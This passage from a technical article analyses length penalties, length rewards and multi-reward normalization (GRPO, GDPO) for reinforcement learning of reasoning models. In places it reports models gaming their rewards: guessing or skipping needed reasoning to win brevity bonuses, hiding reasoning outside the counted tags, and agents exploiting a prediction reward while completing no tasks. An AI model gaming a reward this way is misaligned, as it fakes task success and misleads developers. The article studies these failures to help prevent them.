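In verl, the filter's metric has to be accuracy to remove groups whose responses differ only in length. If a developer selects the final reward instead, these groups stay in the batch. NVIDIA's version keeps every group whose rewards have a standard deviation above zero, so it also keeps these groups if the software applies the length penalty before the filter.

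Some developers want groups with all-correct or all-wrong results to contribute to the update. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, adds six secondary rewards, including a length penalty, partly for this reason. With group-std normalization, the length penalty then has full strength on problems the model has already mastered, so in practice it rewards brevity even if the developer only meant to prevent truncation.

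### Letting the model finish

Forced interruption avoids most truncation without any penalty. Khatri and colleagues interrupt the response at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens by inserting a sentence telling the model that time is up and it should give its final answer. The model then has about 2,000 more tokens to answer, so the verifier can score an answer.

In runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, they replaced interruptions with a penalty over the last 2,000 tokens before a limit of 14,000 and saw no improvement. Interruptions are therefore a reasonable alternative for a model that can give a sensible answer when its reasoning is cut short. They worked especially well on the larger model in the study, where the share of truncated responses stayed below 2%.

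### Choosing the limit, the penalty zone and the factor

The share of responses truncated at the length limit is the best guide to whether the limit is high enough. Khatri and colleagues found that shares of 10–15% typically destabilized training, and performance didn't recover without intervention. In their stable runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. Skywork's run started at 40% without collapsing, but its share fell quickly. A rising share late in training is therefore a stronger warning sign than a high share at the start.

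Starting with a low length limit saves compute. Skywork reached the same accuracy with 8,000 tokens followed by 16,000 as with 16,000 throughout, and saved about 100 training hours over 1,000 steps. The limit is best raised once the share of truncated responses has stopped falling and scores have leveled off. *rStar2-Agent* raised its limit from 8,000 to 12,000 tokens after 300 steps, when about 10% of responses were truncated, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 72.1% to 77.0% during the next stage.

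A high length limit is worthwhile if the developer has enough compute for a long run. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the estimated ceiling on the pass rate rose from 0.610 to 0.645, but the model needed more than four times as much compute to make half of its total gain.

DAPO's penalty zone is the last fifth of the length limit. *BFS-PO* (2026) uses the same proportion for other limits, and *ReToolSQL* uses the last quarter, from 6,000 to 8,000 tokens. None of these papers compares different widths. Scaling the zone with the limit is sensible because a fixed zone of 4,096 tokens would cover half of an 8,192-token limit and penalize many responses in no danger of truncation. The zone should start above the length of most correct responses. If many correct responses already fall inside it, the developer should raise the limit first.

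The penalty factor, which is the largest deduction for length, should be smaller than the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers, so that a correct response always scores higher than a short wrong one. DAPO's factor of 1 is half of its gap. *ReToolSQL* uses 0.5 and reports that the exact values of secondary rewards matter little as long as the main reward dominates, but its developers did not search over the weights. When the model rarely succeeds and often reaches the length limit, a smaller factor makes training less likely to reinforce short wrong answers. At a pass rate of 5%, this reinforcement starts when 10% of responses are truncated with DAPO's factor, and when 20% are truncated with half that factor.

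For most runs, the evidence favors scoring truncated responses as wrong and adding either a graded penalty or interruptions. Masking is worth trying for a short stage early in training, when a tight limit cuts off a large share of sound reasoning. The developer should keep the masked responses in the group's statistics, track the share of responses that are truncated, and turn masking off once the limit is no longer tight.

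## Rewarding shorter reasoning

An overlong penalty has no effect on most responses. Under DAPO's settings, a model that spends 15,000 tokens on a problem it could solve in 3,000 is not penalized. A length reward favors the shorter of two correct responses even when both are far below the limit, which saves computation during training and use. The risk is that it also favors responses that are short because the model guessed or skipped steps it needed.

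### Kimi k1.5's length reward

Kimi k1.5's responses grew much longer during reinforcement learning. The extra reasoning improved its results, but it was expensive, and the developers note that people often dislike overthinking. *Kimi k1.5* therefore adds a length reward, which compares each response with the shortest and longest in its group:

$$S_i = 0.5 - \frac{|o_i| - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

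Here $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest response lengths in the group, in tokens. A correct response gets $S_i$. A wrong one gets $S_i$ if that is negative and 0 otherwise, so it never gets a positive reward for being short. If all responses have the same length, they all get 0.

For a group of four responses, the length rewards are

| Length in tokens | If correct | If wrong |
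|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Length affects the reward only through a response's position between the shortest and longest responses in its group. If the longest response had 34,000 tokens instead of 10,000, the 6,000-token response would earn 0.375 instead of 0. In a group whose lengths range only from 2,000 to 2,010 tokens, the longest response still earns a full point less than the shortest if both are correct.

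### How large the weight can be

The developers multiply $S_i$ by a weight $w$ and add the result to the correctness score. The report gives no value for $w$ where it introduces the reward, so anyone copying the method has to choose one.

As with the overlong penalty, every correct response should score higher than every wrong one. With correctness scores of 1 and 0, the longest correct response earns $1 - 0.5w$, and a short wrong one earns 0. The requirement is therefore

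$$1 - 0.5w > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w < 2$$

At $w = 2$ the two responses earn the same total reward. If correct and wrong answers earn 1 and −1, the gap between their rewards doubles and the limit on $w$ becomes 4.

Keeping $w$ below 2 doesn't guarantee that reasoning earns more than giving up. Suppose reasoning a problem through succeeds with probability $p$ and produces the longest response in the group. That response gets a length reward of −0.5 whether it is right or wrong, so its average total reward is $p - 0.5w$. An instant wrong answer earns 0, so giving up earns more when $p < 0.5w$. An instant guess that is right with probability $q$ does better still, earning $q(1 + 0.5w)$ on average. The table gives the success rate below which reasoning earns less than each shortcut.

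| Weight | Giving up | A guess that is right one time in four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 88% |

This is a worst case, because full reasoning won't always give the longest response. It still suggests a weight nearer 0.1 or 0.2 than 1 for problems the model seldom solves. Whatever the weight, the model may learn to guess instead of reasoning if answers are easy to guess. Kimi's developers excluded multiple-choice and true/false questions, and they removed any general question whose answer the model could guess within eight attempts without reasoning. They did this to avoid rewarding right answers reached by wrong reasoning, but it also makes a guess less likely to earn the length reward.

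Raising the weight on the length reward doesn't always shorten responses. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), which trains models to stop reasoning sooner, reports that responses became far too long both when the length weight was below the accuracy weight and when it was above. The paper attributes both results to the accuracy reward dominating, in the second case because the two rewards had different scales. This explanation is hard to reconcile with a simple weighted sum, where a larger weight strengthens the length term. Still, the result is a reason to try several weights and measure the resulting lengths.

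### Why the reward starts late

In preliminary experiments, Kimi's developers found that the length penalty could slow early training. They say they warm it up gradually, but in the schedule they describe, the model trains first without the penalty and then with a constant penalty for the rest of the run.

The formula suggests why penalizing length early in training is harmful. Suppose all four responses in the example are wrong. Their total rewards are 0, 0, 0 and $-0.5w$, and subtracting the mean gives the three shorter ones an advantage of $+0.125w$ and the longest one $-0.375w$. The model therefore learns to write shorter responses, even though they are no more correct. Groups with no correct responses are common at the start of training, when the model may still need to learn that longer reasoning helps.

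*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a more extreme case, a reward that gave 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning and smaller bonuses for correct answers with longer reasoning. The model trained with it reached only 3.0% accuracy. The paper attributes this to the bonus dominating the gradient before the model could solve any problems. However, a bonus for correct answers has no effect on a group without any, so this explanation only works if the model sometimes guessed correctly.

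Kimi's developers also use the length reward in a separate phase after ordinary reinforcement learning to produce a model that answers briefly. They start from the version with the best balance of performance and length and lower the maximum response length considerably.

### When correct answers become less likely

A correct response can score higher than every wrong one and still get a negative advantage. If all four responses in the example are correct and $w$ is 1, the mean-only advantages are +0.44, +0.19, −0.06 and −0.56, so training makes the last two responses less likely even though they are correct.

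*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, blames this effect for a decline in one of them. Its length reward is simpler than Kimi's. In groups that qualify for it, a correct response earns 1 if it is no longer than the median correct response and $1 - d$ if it is longer, while a wrong one earns 0. The developers set $d$ to 0.5. If a share $q$ of the correct responses are short, the group's mean reward is $p\,(1 - d(1-q))$, and a long correct response falls below it when

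$$p > \frac{1-d}{1-d(1-q)}$$

If a correct response earns a reward of 1, minus a penalty $d$ when it is long, and an incorrect response earns 0, a long correct response can have a negative advantage. With $d = 0.5$ and half of the correct responses short, this happens when the pass rate is above two thirds. For example, in a group of 16 with 12 correct, the mean reward is 0.5625, so a long correct response, which earns 0.5, has an advantage of −0.06 before rescaling. Lowering $d$ to 0.1 raises the threshold to about 95%.

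The Metis model for mathematics and science reasoning had a length budget of 1,240 tokens. *Think Twice* attributes its decline to negative advantages on valid derivations of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens, not to the cap on response length. The developers later added a clamp, presumably to keep such advantages from going negative, but they didn't retrain this model with it, so the diagnosis is plausible but untested.

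When every response in a group is correct, any reward for brevity must make the longer responses less likely, because the probabilities add up to one. This is harmful when the longer responses contain habits, such as checking a result, that the model needs on harder problems.

Nohara and colleagues provide some evidence that negative advantages are only part of the problem. One of their methods, DRPO, gives shorter correct responses a larger weight but never penalizes a correct response. On their distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy still rose with response length up to a peak, as it did with two ordinary length penalties. Too strong a preference for short responses therefore seems able to lower accuracy even if training reinforces every correct response.

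### A reward that depends on the other responses

Kimi's length reward makes the baseline depend on the response being scored, so the usual argument that subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the gradient does not apply. A response's length can change the shortest or longest length in the group, which changes the other responses' rewards and therefore the mean that the software subtracts.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* shows that if a reward treats the other responses in a group alike, the update on average follows each response's own reward minus $1/(G-1)$ times the combined reward of the others. A response therefore benefits from lowering the others' rewards as well as from raising its own. The paper is about rewards for varied or representative answers and doesn't discuss length, but the theorem applies to Kimi's reward because it also treats the other responses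 alike.

In the example with four correct responses, suppose the longest has 14,000 tokens instead of 10,000. Its own length reward stays at −0.5, but the other three are now shorter by comparison, so their combined length reward rises from 0.75 to 1. A third of that gain, about 0.08, counts against the long response. A response that is already the shortest also gains slightly by becoming even shorter. Both effects favor shorter responses, which is what a developer wants from a length reward.

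The paper's remedy, Team-GRPO, would be a mistake here. It credits each response with its effect on the group's total reward, so the 14,000-token response would get credit for raising the others' length rewards. In a group of two correct responses of different lengths, the length rewards are always 0.5 and −0.5, and Team-GRPO would cancel them completely. Ordinary mean subtraction instead doubles their weight relative to correctness. In a group of $G$ responses, it multiplies the relative weight of terms with a constant sum by $G/(G-1)$, an increase of only 7% at $G = 16$. Kimi's length rewards don't have a constant sum in larger groups, but the distortion should be of similar size, much smaller than the uncertainty about which weight to use.

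Under this formula, the length rewards don't change if every response becomes half as long. Their average therefore can't show whether responses are shrinking, and the pressure to be brief doesn't weaken as they get shorter. With a penalty on the absolute number of tokens, the pressure does weaken. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which a correct response of $|o|$ tokens earns $1 - \gamma|o|$ and a wrong one earns 0. Halving all lengths then halves the reward differences between correct responses, though dividing by the group's standard deviation would restore them in groups where every answer is correct.

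### Target lengths

Instead of always favoring the shorter response, a developer can set a target $T$. With $y$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, two natural forms are

$$R = y - \alpha\,\big|\,|o| - T\,\big| \qquad\text{and}\qquad R = y - \alpha\,\max(0,\ |o| - T)$$

The left-hand reward penalizes any deviation from the target length, while the right-hand one penalizes only excess length. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that suggests search queries to shoppers, argues for the one-sided penalty because a model rewarded for approaching an exact length can pad its output with repetition.

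The simplest one-sided rule, described in *DLER* (2025), gives zero reward to any response over a fixed length limit. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, it treats responses of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens alike, so it doesn't encourage shorter reasoning on easy problems.

A single length target is hard to set because problems need different amounts of reasoning. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) trains models to make decisions, with a length penalty that applies only above a token budget. A budget of 512 tokens roughly halved the reasoning but lowered accuracy on pairs of related decisions to 52.9%, compared with 61.7% for one configuration that had no length penalty and averaged 1,186 tokens. The released models use a budget of 3,072 tokens, far above that average, to limit the accuracy loss on longer computations.

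*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* set a target length in characters, with worse results. The reward was 3 for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters and −1 for any other length, whether or not the answer was correct. The model learned to write short, incomplete derivations and reached 9.4% accuracy.

**A length requested in the prompt.** The same formulas work if the prompt specifies $T$ and its value varies during training, which lets the user choose the length later. The model has to learn to connect the number with its behavior, which isn't guaranteed. When Mohamadi and colleagues stated the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, the model responded only slightly.

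*QLPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with several released models, including L1, which other researchers built to control reasoning length. It reports that some of these models gave shorter responses than its own, typically with noticeable losses on harder tests. The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of requesting a length, because the released models also differ in how their developers trained them.

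### Penalties scaled to difficulty

A third approach penalizes length more on problems the model usually solves. The adaptive length penalty (ALP), which Nohara and colleagues tested, uses the pass rate directly:

$$R = y - \beta\,|o|\,\max\!\left(p,\ \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.00005$, a 6,000-token response loses 0.30 if every response in the group is correct, 0.075 if 25% are correct, and 0.019 if only one of 16 is correct. The penalty also applies to wrong answers, so if $\beta$ is too large, a long correct response can earn less than a short wrong one. At $\beta = 0.0001$, one of the values they used, and a pass rate of 80%, a correct response of 14,000 tokens earns −0.12 and a wrong one of 1,000 tokens earns −0.08. With a maximum of 16,000 tokens, keeping $\beta$ below about 0.00006 prevents this.

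Other recipes vary the idea:

- *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) scales a penalty near the length limit by $p^\gamma$ for correct responses. With $\gamma = 2$, the penalty at a pass rate of 50% is a quarter of its full value. Truncated responses always get the full penalty.
- *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) measures a correct response's distance from the mean length of the correct ones, in standard deviations, and penalizes it more on simple questions. Wrong answers get no length term.
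- *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) rewards longer responses on problems with a pass rate below a threshold $\theta$, with strength $\theta - p$, and shorter ones on the rest.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) questions the assumption behind these designs that hard problems benefit most from extra reasoning. The study sampled responses from three Qwen3 models and sorted questions by how often the model solved them. Response length made little difference to accuracy on questions solved at most 25% or more than 75% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy peaked at lengths typical of correct responses.

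The method itself partly produces this pattern. Accuracy can't vary much with length on questions the model almost never or almost always solves, and because the study measures length relative to correct responses, accuracy is likely to peak near their average length. The study is still a useful warning that lengthening responses to very hard problems may not help.

### What shorter responses cost

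Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with several kinds of length control at different strengths, keeping the rest of the setup the same. In many comparisons, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 19.5% on AIME 2024 without a penalty, using over 12,000 tokens per response, and 24.7% with the best ALP setting, using about 6,600. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B also did best at an intermediate length, and still did when they raised the token limit in testing from 32,000 to 64,000, so truncation doesn't explain the pattern on that model.

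On AIME 2025, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base rose with response length throughout, from 13.3% to 21.5%. A length penalty chosen using only AIME 2024 would therefore have lowered accuracy on AIME 2025. Each competition has only 30 problems, so part of the difference between them may be chance. Nohara and colleagues suggest that AIME 2025, the hardest of their tests, needs longer reasoning than any of their models produced.

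They also found that as responses grew longer, the model's answers to a problem varied more, but its most frequent answer kept becoming more accurate, even where the accuracy of single responses had leveled off or fallen. An application that samples many responses and takes the most common answer therefore benefits more from long reasoning than one that samples a single response.

Chen and colleagues shorten responses without changing the reward. Their method samples 16 responses per problem and trains on 8, keeping the proportion of correct ones about the same. It selects three correct responses from the shorter half for every one from the longer half, and reverses this ratio for wrong responses. If 8 of the 16 are correct, it trains on three short and one long correct response, and one short and three long wrong ones. Because the reward is unchanged, correct responses always have a positive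 advantage in groups that also contain wrong ones. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 and average length in tokens.

| Model | GRPO | QLPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 40.8%, 9,674 | 40.8%, 6,285 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.1%, 12,237 | 57.9%, 9,223 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28.3%, 1,880 | 29.1%, 1,446 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.3%, 13,355 | 82.1%, 9,692 |

Responses became 23% to 35% shorter with almost no change in accuracy. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the strongest model, scored slightly lower on four of the five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues attribute the drops to ordinary variation between training runs. This is plausible, but confirming it would require repeated runs.

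With ordinary GRPO and 16 responses per problem, DeepScaleR-1.5B averaged 14,734 tokens across the five benchmarks, compared with 8,090 with QLPO, so the extra sampling did not cause the shortening. GRPO reached nearly the same accuracy but took twice as long to train. Keeping a few long correct responses also matters, since dropping all of them made the selection too aggressive.

Shortening reasoning more aggressively lowers accuracy more. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the length of the whole response shortened reasoning by over 56% but lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.9%. The paper's own method, which distributes the penalty unevenly across the steps of a response, cut the average length from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens, about 25%, at the same accuracy. Together, these results suggest that a quarter to a third of the tokens can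 often be removed with little loss of accuracy, while a cut of more than half needs careful testing on hard problems.

### Signs that the pressure is too strong

**Accuracy falls mainly on hard problems.** An average over many easy problems can hide the drop. In the stepwise study, a uniform penalty on every step badly hurt performance on difficult tests such as AIME. Kimi k1.5's short-answer version scored 94.6% on MATH-500, compared with 96.2% for the long-reasoning version, and 60.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.5%. The developers used several methods to shorten its answers, so the length reward may account for only part of the gap.

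**The model guesses early.** The shopping model in *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* could write short reasoning either because a shopper's intent was obvious or because it had guessed a popular query without using the input. Under a fixed penalty, it went through a phase of answering directly with little visible reasoning. As the penalty continued, the reasoning disappeared faster than the model could learn to base its queries on the input. If a few common answers make up a growing share of responses, this may be happening.

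If the length penalty counts only the text between the reasoning tags, a model can continue its reasoning in the answer, as Xie and colleagues' model did under their early format rules. Counting every token in the response prevents this.

These problems can appear well after responses first get shorter. *To Think or Not to Think* warns of unexpected behavior from length rewards in later stages of training, so a run that looks healthy at first still needs monitoring. If accuracy on hard problems begins to fall, the developer can lower the length reward's weight or return to an earlier version of the model.

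## Combining several rewards: weights, conditions and the order of normalization

If a correct answer earns 1 and a brief response earns a bonus of 0.1, the developer has weighted correctness ten times as heavily as brevity, but training may not preserve that ratio. A reward term's effective weight is the share of the final advantage it supplies, which depends on what the other responses in the group earned and on when the software normalizes.

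### How a written weight gets lost

Suppose every response in a group is correct and half of them earn the brevity bonus of 0.1. The rewards are 1.1 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.05, and group-std normalization gives advantages of +1 and −1. With a bonus of 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the advantages are still +1 and −1.

Now suppose half the responses are correct, and half the correct responses and half the wrong ones are brief. The rewards are 1.1, 1, 0.1 and 0, and the advantages are 1.09, 0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. Correctness raises a response's advantage by 1.99 and brevity raises it by 0.20, so here the bonus counts for a tenth as much as correctness, as the developer intended.

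If the terms vary independently within the group, term $k$ contributes to the advantage in proportion to its weight $w_k$ times its standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in that group. Its effective weight is then

$$\frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{w_1\sigma_1 + \dots + w_K\sigma_K}$$

For a bonus that half the responses earn, this gives

| Pass rate in the group | Effective weight, bonus 0.1 | Effective weight, bonus 0.01 |
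|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 1/8 or 7/8 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 1/16 or 15/16 | 17% | 2% |
| 0% or 100% | 100% | 100% |

The case in the last row can outweigh the others. Suppose all responses are correct in half of a batch's groups, and half the responses are correct in each of the remaining groups. A bonus of 0.1 then supplies 52% of the total absolute contributions to the advantages, and cutting it to 0.01 lowers that share only to 50%.

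With a mean-only advantage, still only the bonus distinguishes responses in the all-correct group, but it gives them advantages of just ±0.05, compared with ±0.5 for correctness in a half-solved group. A bonus of 0.01 gives ±0.005, so the advantages stay proportional to the bonus's weight.

### A small reward that took over

The most thorough test of this cancellation is the July 2026 agent study by Wang, an independent researcher. Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The model received a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step, it also predicted a few features of what it would observe next, such as its location. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1, and the model received 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous step.

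The changes in score add up to the last score minus the first, so the extra term can alter an episode's total reward by at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success. Even so, all eleven runs that kept this term with ordinary group-std normalization collapsed. On ALFWorld, the models ended up predicting their observations perfectly, using all 50 steps and completing no tasks.

When every attempt in a group fails, none earns the 10-point reward, and the prediction term may be the main source of variation. If it is, the division cancels its coefficient $\lambda$, just as it cancels the size of the brevity bonus in an all-correct group. A model that improves its predictions by staying in familiar places fails more often, which produces more groups in which every attempt fails.

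The results below are success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over the last six checks during training. The standard error is about 3.4 points.

| Reward and normalizer | Success |
|---|---|
| Success only, group-std | 49.5% |
| With prediction term, $\lambda = 0.1$, group-std | 1.0% |
| With prediction term, $\lambda = 0.03$, group-std | 0.0% |
| With prediction term, $\lambda = 0.01$, group-std | 1.0% |
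| With prediction term, group-std, all-failed groups dropped | 39.6% |
| With prediction term, mean-only | 51.6% |
| Success only, mean-only | 52.6% |

The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 at all three coefficients, with no trend. They could be this large because the software pooled the rewards from every step of the four attempts, up to 200 in total. In a group of 200, one reward can lie about 14 sample standard deviations from the mean, compared with at most 1.5 in a group of four. Developers who train agents should check what their software counts as a group.

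Removing the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse, but the prediction term then brought no benefit. Slowly fading out the coefficient $\lambda$ didn't help, because success was already falling when $\lambda$ had dropped only to 0.068. A control with random rewards of similar variance lowered success to 23.4% without a full collapse, so a full collapse also seems to require a reward the model can exploit.

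WebShop, a simulated online shop, gives partial scores, so task rewards are rarely exactly equal. Adding the prediction term still cut success from 60.4% to 1.0%, and mean-only advantages restored it to 59.4%. Cancellation can therefore happen even when correctness scores differ, as long as they differ less than the secondary term does.

Most of these runs used a single random seed, and all the main comparisons used one model family and one agent framework. The cancellation applies equally to mathematics problems with one response each, but how quickly a model would exploit a given term there is unknown.

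### GDPO: normalize first, then add

In January 2026, NVIDIA published GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which changes the order of the arithmetic. It has four steps:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each normalized reward by its weight.
3. Add the results for each response.
4. Normalize these sums over the whole batch.

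For response $i$ and reward $k$,

$$A_i^{(k)} = \frac{r_i^{(k)} - \operatorname{mean}(r^{(k)})}{\operatorname{std}(r^{(k)})}, \qquad A_i = w_1A_i^{(1)} + \dots + w_KA_i^{(K)}$$

and the last step divides every $A_i$ by the standard deviation of all of them in the batch. (The mean is already zero.) This keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. Without it, some of NVIDIA's runs failed to converge.

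*MO-GRPO* (2025) had earlier shown that GRPO favors whichever reward varies most, and proposed a similar solution, reweighting rewards by their variance. It reports less reward hacking in translation and instruction-following tasks.

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, a different group from the one behind Dr. GRPO, explain their method with two responses and two rewards of 0 or 1. They use the sample standard deviation, which is why the values are 0.71 instead of 1:

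| Total rewards | Add, then normalize | Normalize, then add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

Ordinary GRPO gives a response that is better on both rewards the same advantage as one that is better on only one. GDPO gives the response that is better on both twice the advantage. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation also doubles the advantage, from 0.5 to 1.

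The paper also counts how many distinct advantage values each method can produce, and GDPO produces far more than the alternatives. That count is a poor measure of quality, since adding random noise would also raise it. One of the paper's examples is wrong when the two rewards have equal weights. Three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one criterion and 0, 0, 1 on the other, and the paper claims that GDPO gives them nonzero advantages. The normalized rewards are exact opposites, so they cancel and every advantage is zero.

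*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple study of image captioning, proves a more general version of the objection to GRPO. If the other responses stay fixed, a response's advantage depends only on its total reward, so any two combinations of rewards with the same total give the same advantage. Whether this is a flaw depends on how the developer chose the weights. If the weights express how much of one quality is worth giving up for another, responses with equal totals should get equal advantages.

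GDPO's benefit is clearer in the all-correct group. The correctness reward contributes nothing there because it is constant. The brevity reward normalizes to ±1, and its weight of 0.1 reduces this to ±0.1. In the half-solved group, correctness contributes ±1 and brevity ±0.1. If the batch contains equal numbers of both groups, the last step divides all the values by 0.71, which gives ±0.14 in the all-correct group and 1.54, 1.26, −1.26 and −1.54 in the half-solved group. With GDPO, lowering the weight to 0.01 makes brevity ten times weaker in both groups.

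This works only if the software applies the weight after normalizing. Changing the reward function to return 0.1 instead of 1 has no effect, because step 1 cancels the factor. In TRL, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developer sets the aggregation option to "normalize_then_sum" and lists the weights in a separate setting.

### Tool calling

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calls, using *ToolRL*'s correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four responses per example, and repeated each run five times. The table gives average results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use.

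| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO's lead is consistent but modest, and on the larger model the difference in format is under one point.

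Without the division, the 1.5-billion-parameter model never learned the format (0%), although it reached about the same correctness reward in training as with GDPO. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that removing the standard deviation can destabilize training with several rewards. A simpler explanation may be that correctness spans six points and format only one, and that the model rarely followed the format at first. With a mean-only advantage, a single well-formed response among four gets +0.75 for format, while differences in correctness can contribute up to several points. Dividing by the group's standard deviation raises that format signal to 1.73 when the four correctness scores are equal.

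The same stretching that ruined Wang's agents probably helped here, because the developers wanted the model to learn the small reward quickly. Rescaling correctness to the range from 0 to 1, or raising the format weight, might have made the mean-only version work, but the study included neither change.

### Mathematics with a length target

The mathematics experiments used a correctness reward of 0 or 1 and a length reward of 1 for any response of up to 4,000 tokens. Training ran for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per problem and a limit of 8,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME, followed by a comma and the share of responses over 4,000 tokens.

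| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

On AIME, GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO and kept more responses short, but both methods left every model below its starting accuracy. On easier tests the two were close, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead.

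In the runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, but it began to fall again after 400 steps under GRPO, while it kept improving under GDPO.

One setting in this comparison favors GDPO. *DAPO* filters groups by accuracy, but these runs filter them by total reward, so they keep the all-correct and all-wrong groups, where GRPO amplifies the length reward most. It is unknown how much of GDPO's lead would remain if GRPO used *DAPO*'s accuracy filter.

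Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight of the length reward for the 7-billion-parameter model. They also tried a conditioned reward, which pays for brevity only if the answer is correct:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and } |o| \le 4{,}000 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The AIME results, again with accuracy first and the over-length share second, were

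| Length weight | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

Cutting the plain reward's weight to a quarter barely loosened the length constraint. A weight determines how strongly training pushes the model toward a reward, but if the target is easy to meet and little opposes it, the model will eventually meet it even with a small weight.

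Conditioning had a much larger effect. Under GDPO at full weight, it raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but it also raised the share of responses over the length target from 0.2% to 12.3%. Since AIME has few problems and the paper reports no repeated runs for mathematics, differences of a point or two between neighboring rows mean little. Averages over all five mathematics tests are steadier. GRPO with a conditioned length reward weighted 0.5 and GDPO with one weighted 1 both averaged 70.4% accuracy, but 17.1% of responses exceeded the length target under GRPO, compared with 4.9% under GDPO.

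The conditioned weight is not a smooth dial either. Between 0.75 and 0.25, GDPO's over-length share on AIME hardly moved.

### Why the condition helps

A plain length reward favors short failures when every answer is wrong, and in a mixed group it can cancel correctness. Take a group of eight with four correct responses, where half of the correct and half of the wrong ones are short. With both weights at 1, GDPO's advantages before the batch step are

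| Response | Plain length reward | Conditioned length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | +2 | +2.73 |
| Correct but long | 0 | +0.42 |
| Wrong but short | 0 | −1.58 |
| Wrong and long | −2 | −1.58 |

With the plain reward, a short wrong answer gets the same score as a long correct one. The condition separates their scores by two points, and it removes the length signal from groups without a correct answer.

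The condition also makes correctness count for more. With it, the average correct response in this table is 3.15 above a wrong one, compared with 2 without it, because only correct responses can now earn the length reward. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the general effect, in which positively correlated rewards reinforce each other under GDPO. Two rewards that measure nearly the same quality act like one reward with twice the weight, which a developer may not have intended.

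The condition has no effect on groups where every response is correct, so longer responses there still get negative advantages. GRPO gives these advantages the same magnitude at any length weight, whereas GDPO multiplies them by the weight. Conditioning and separate normalization therefore fix problems in different groups, which may be why the combination did best.

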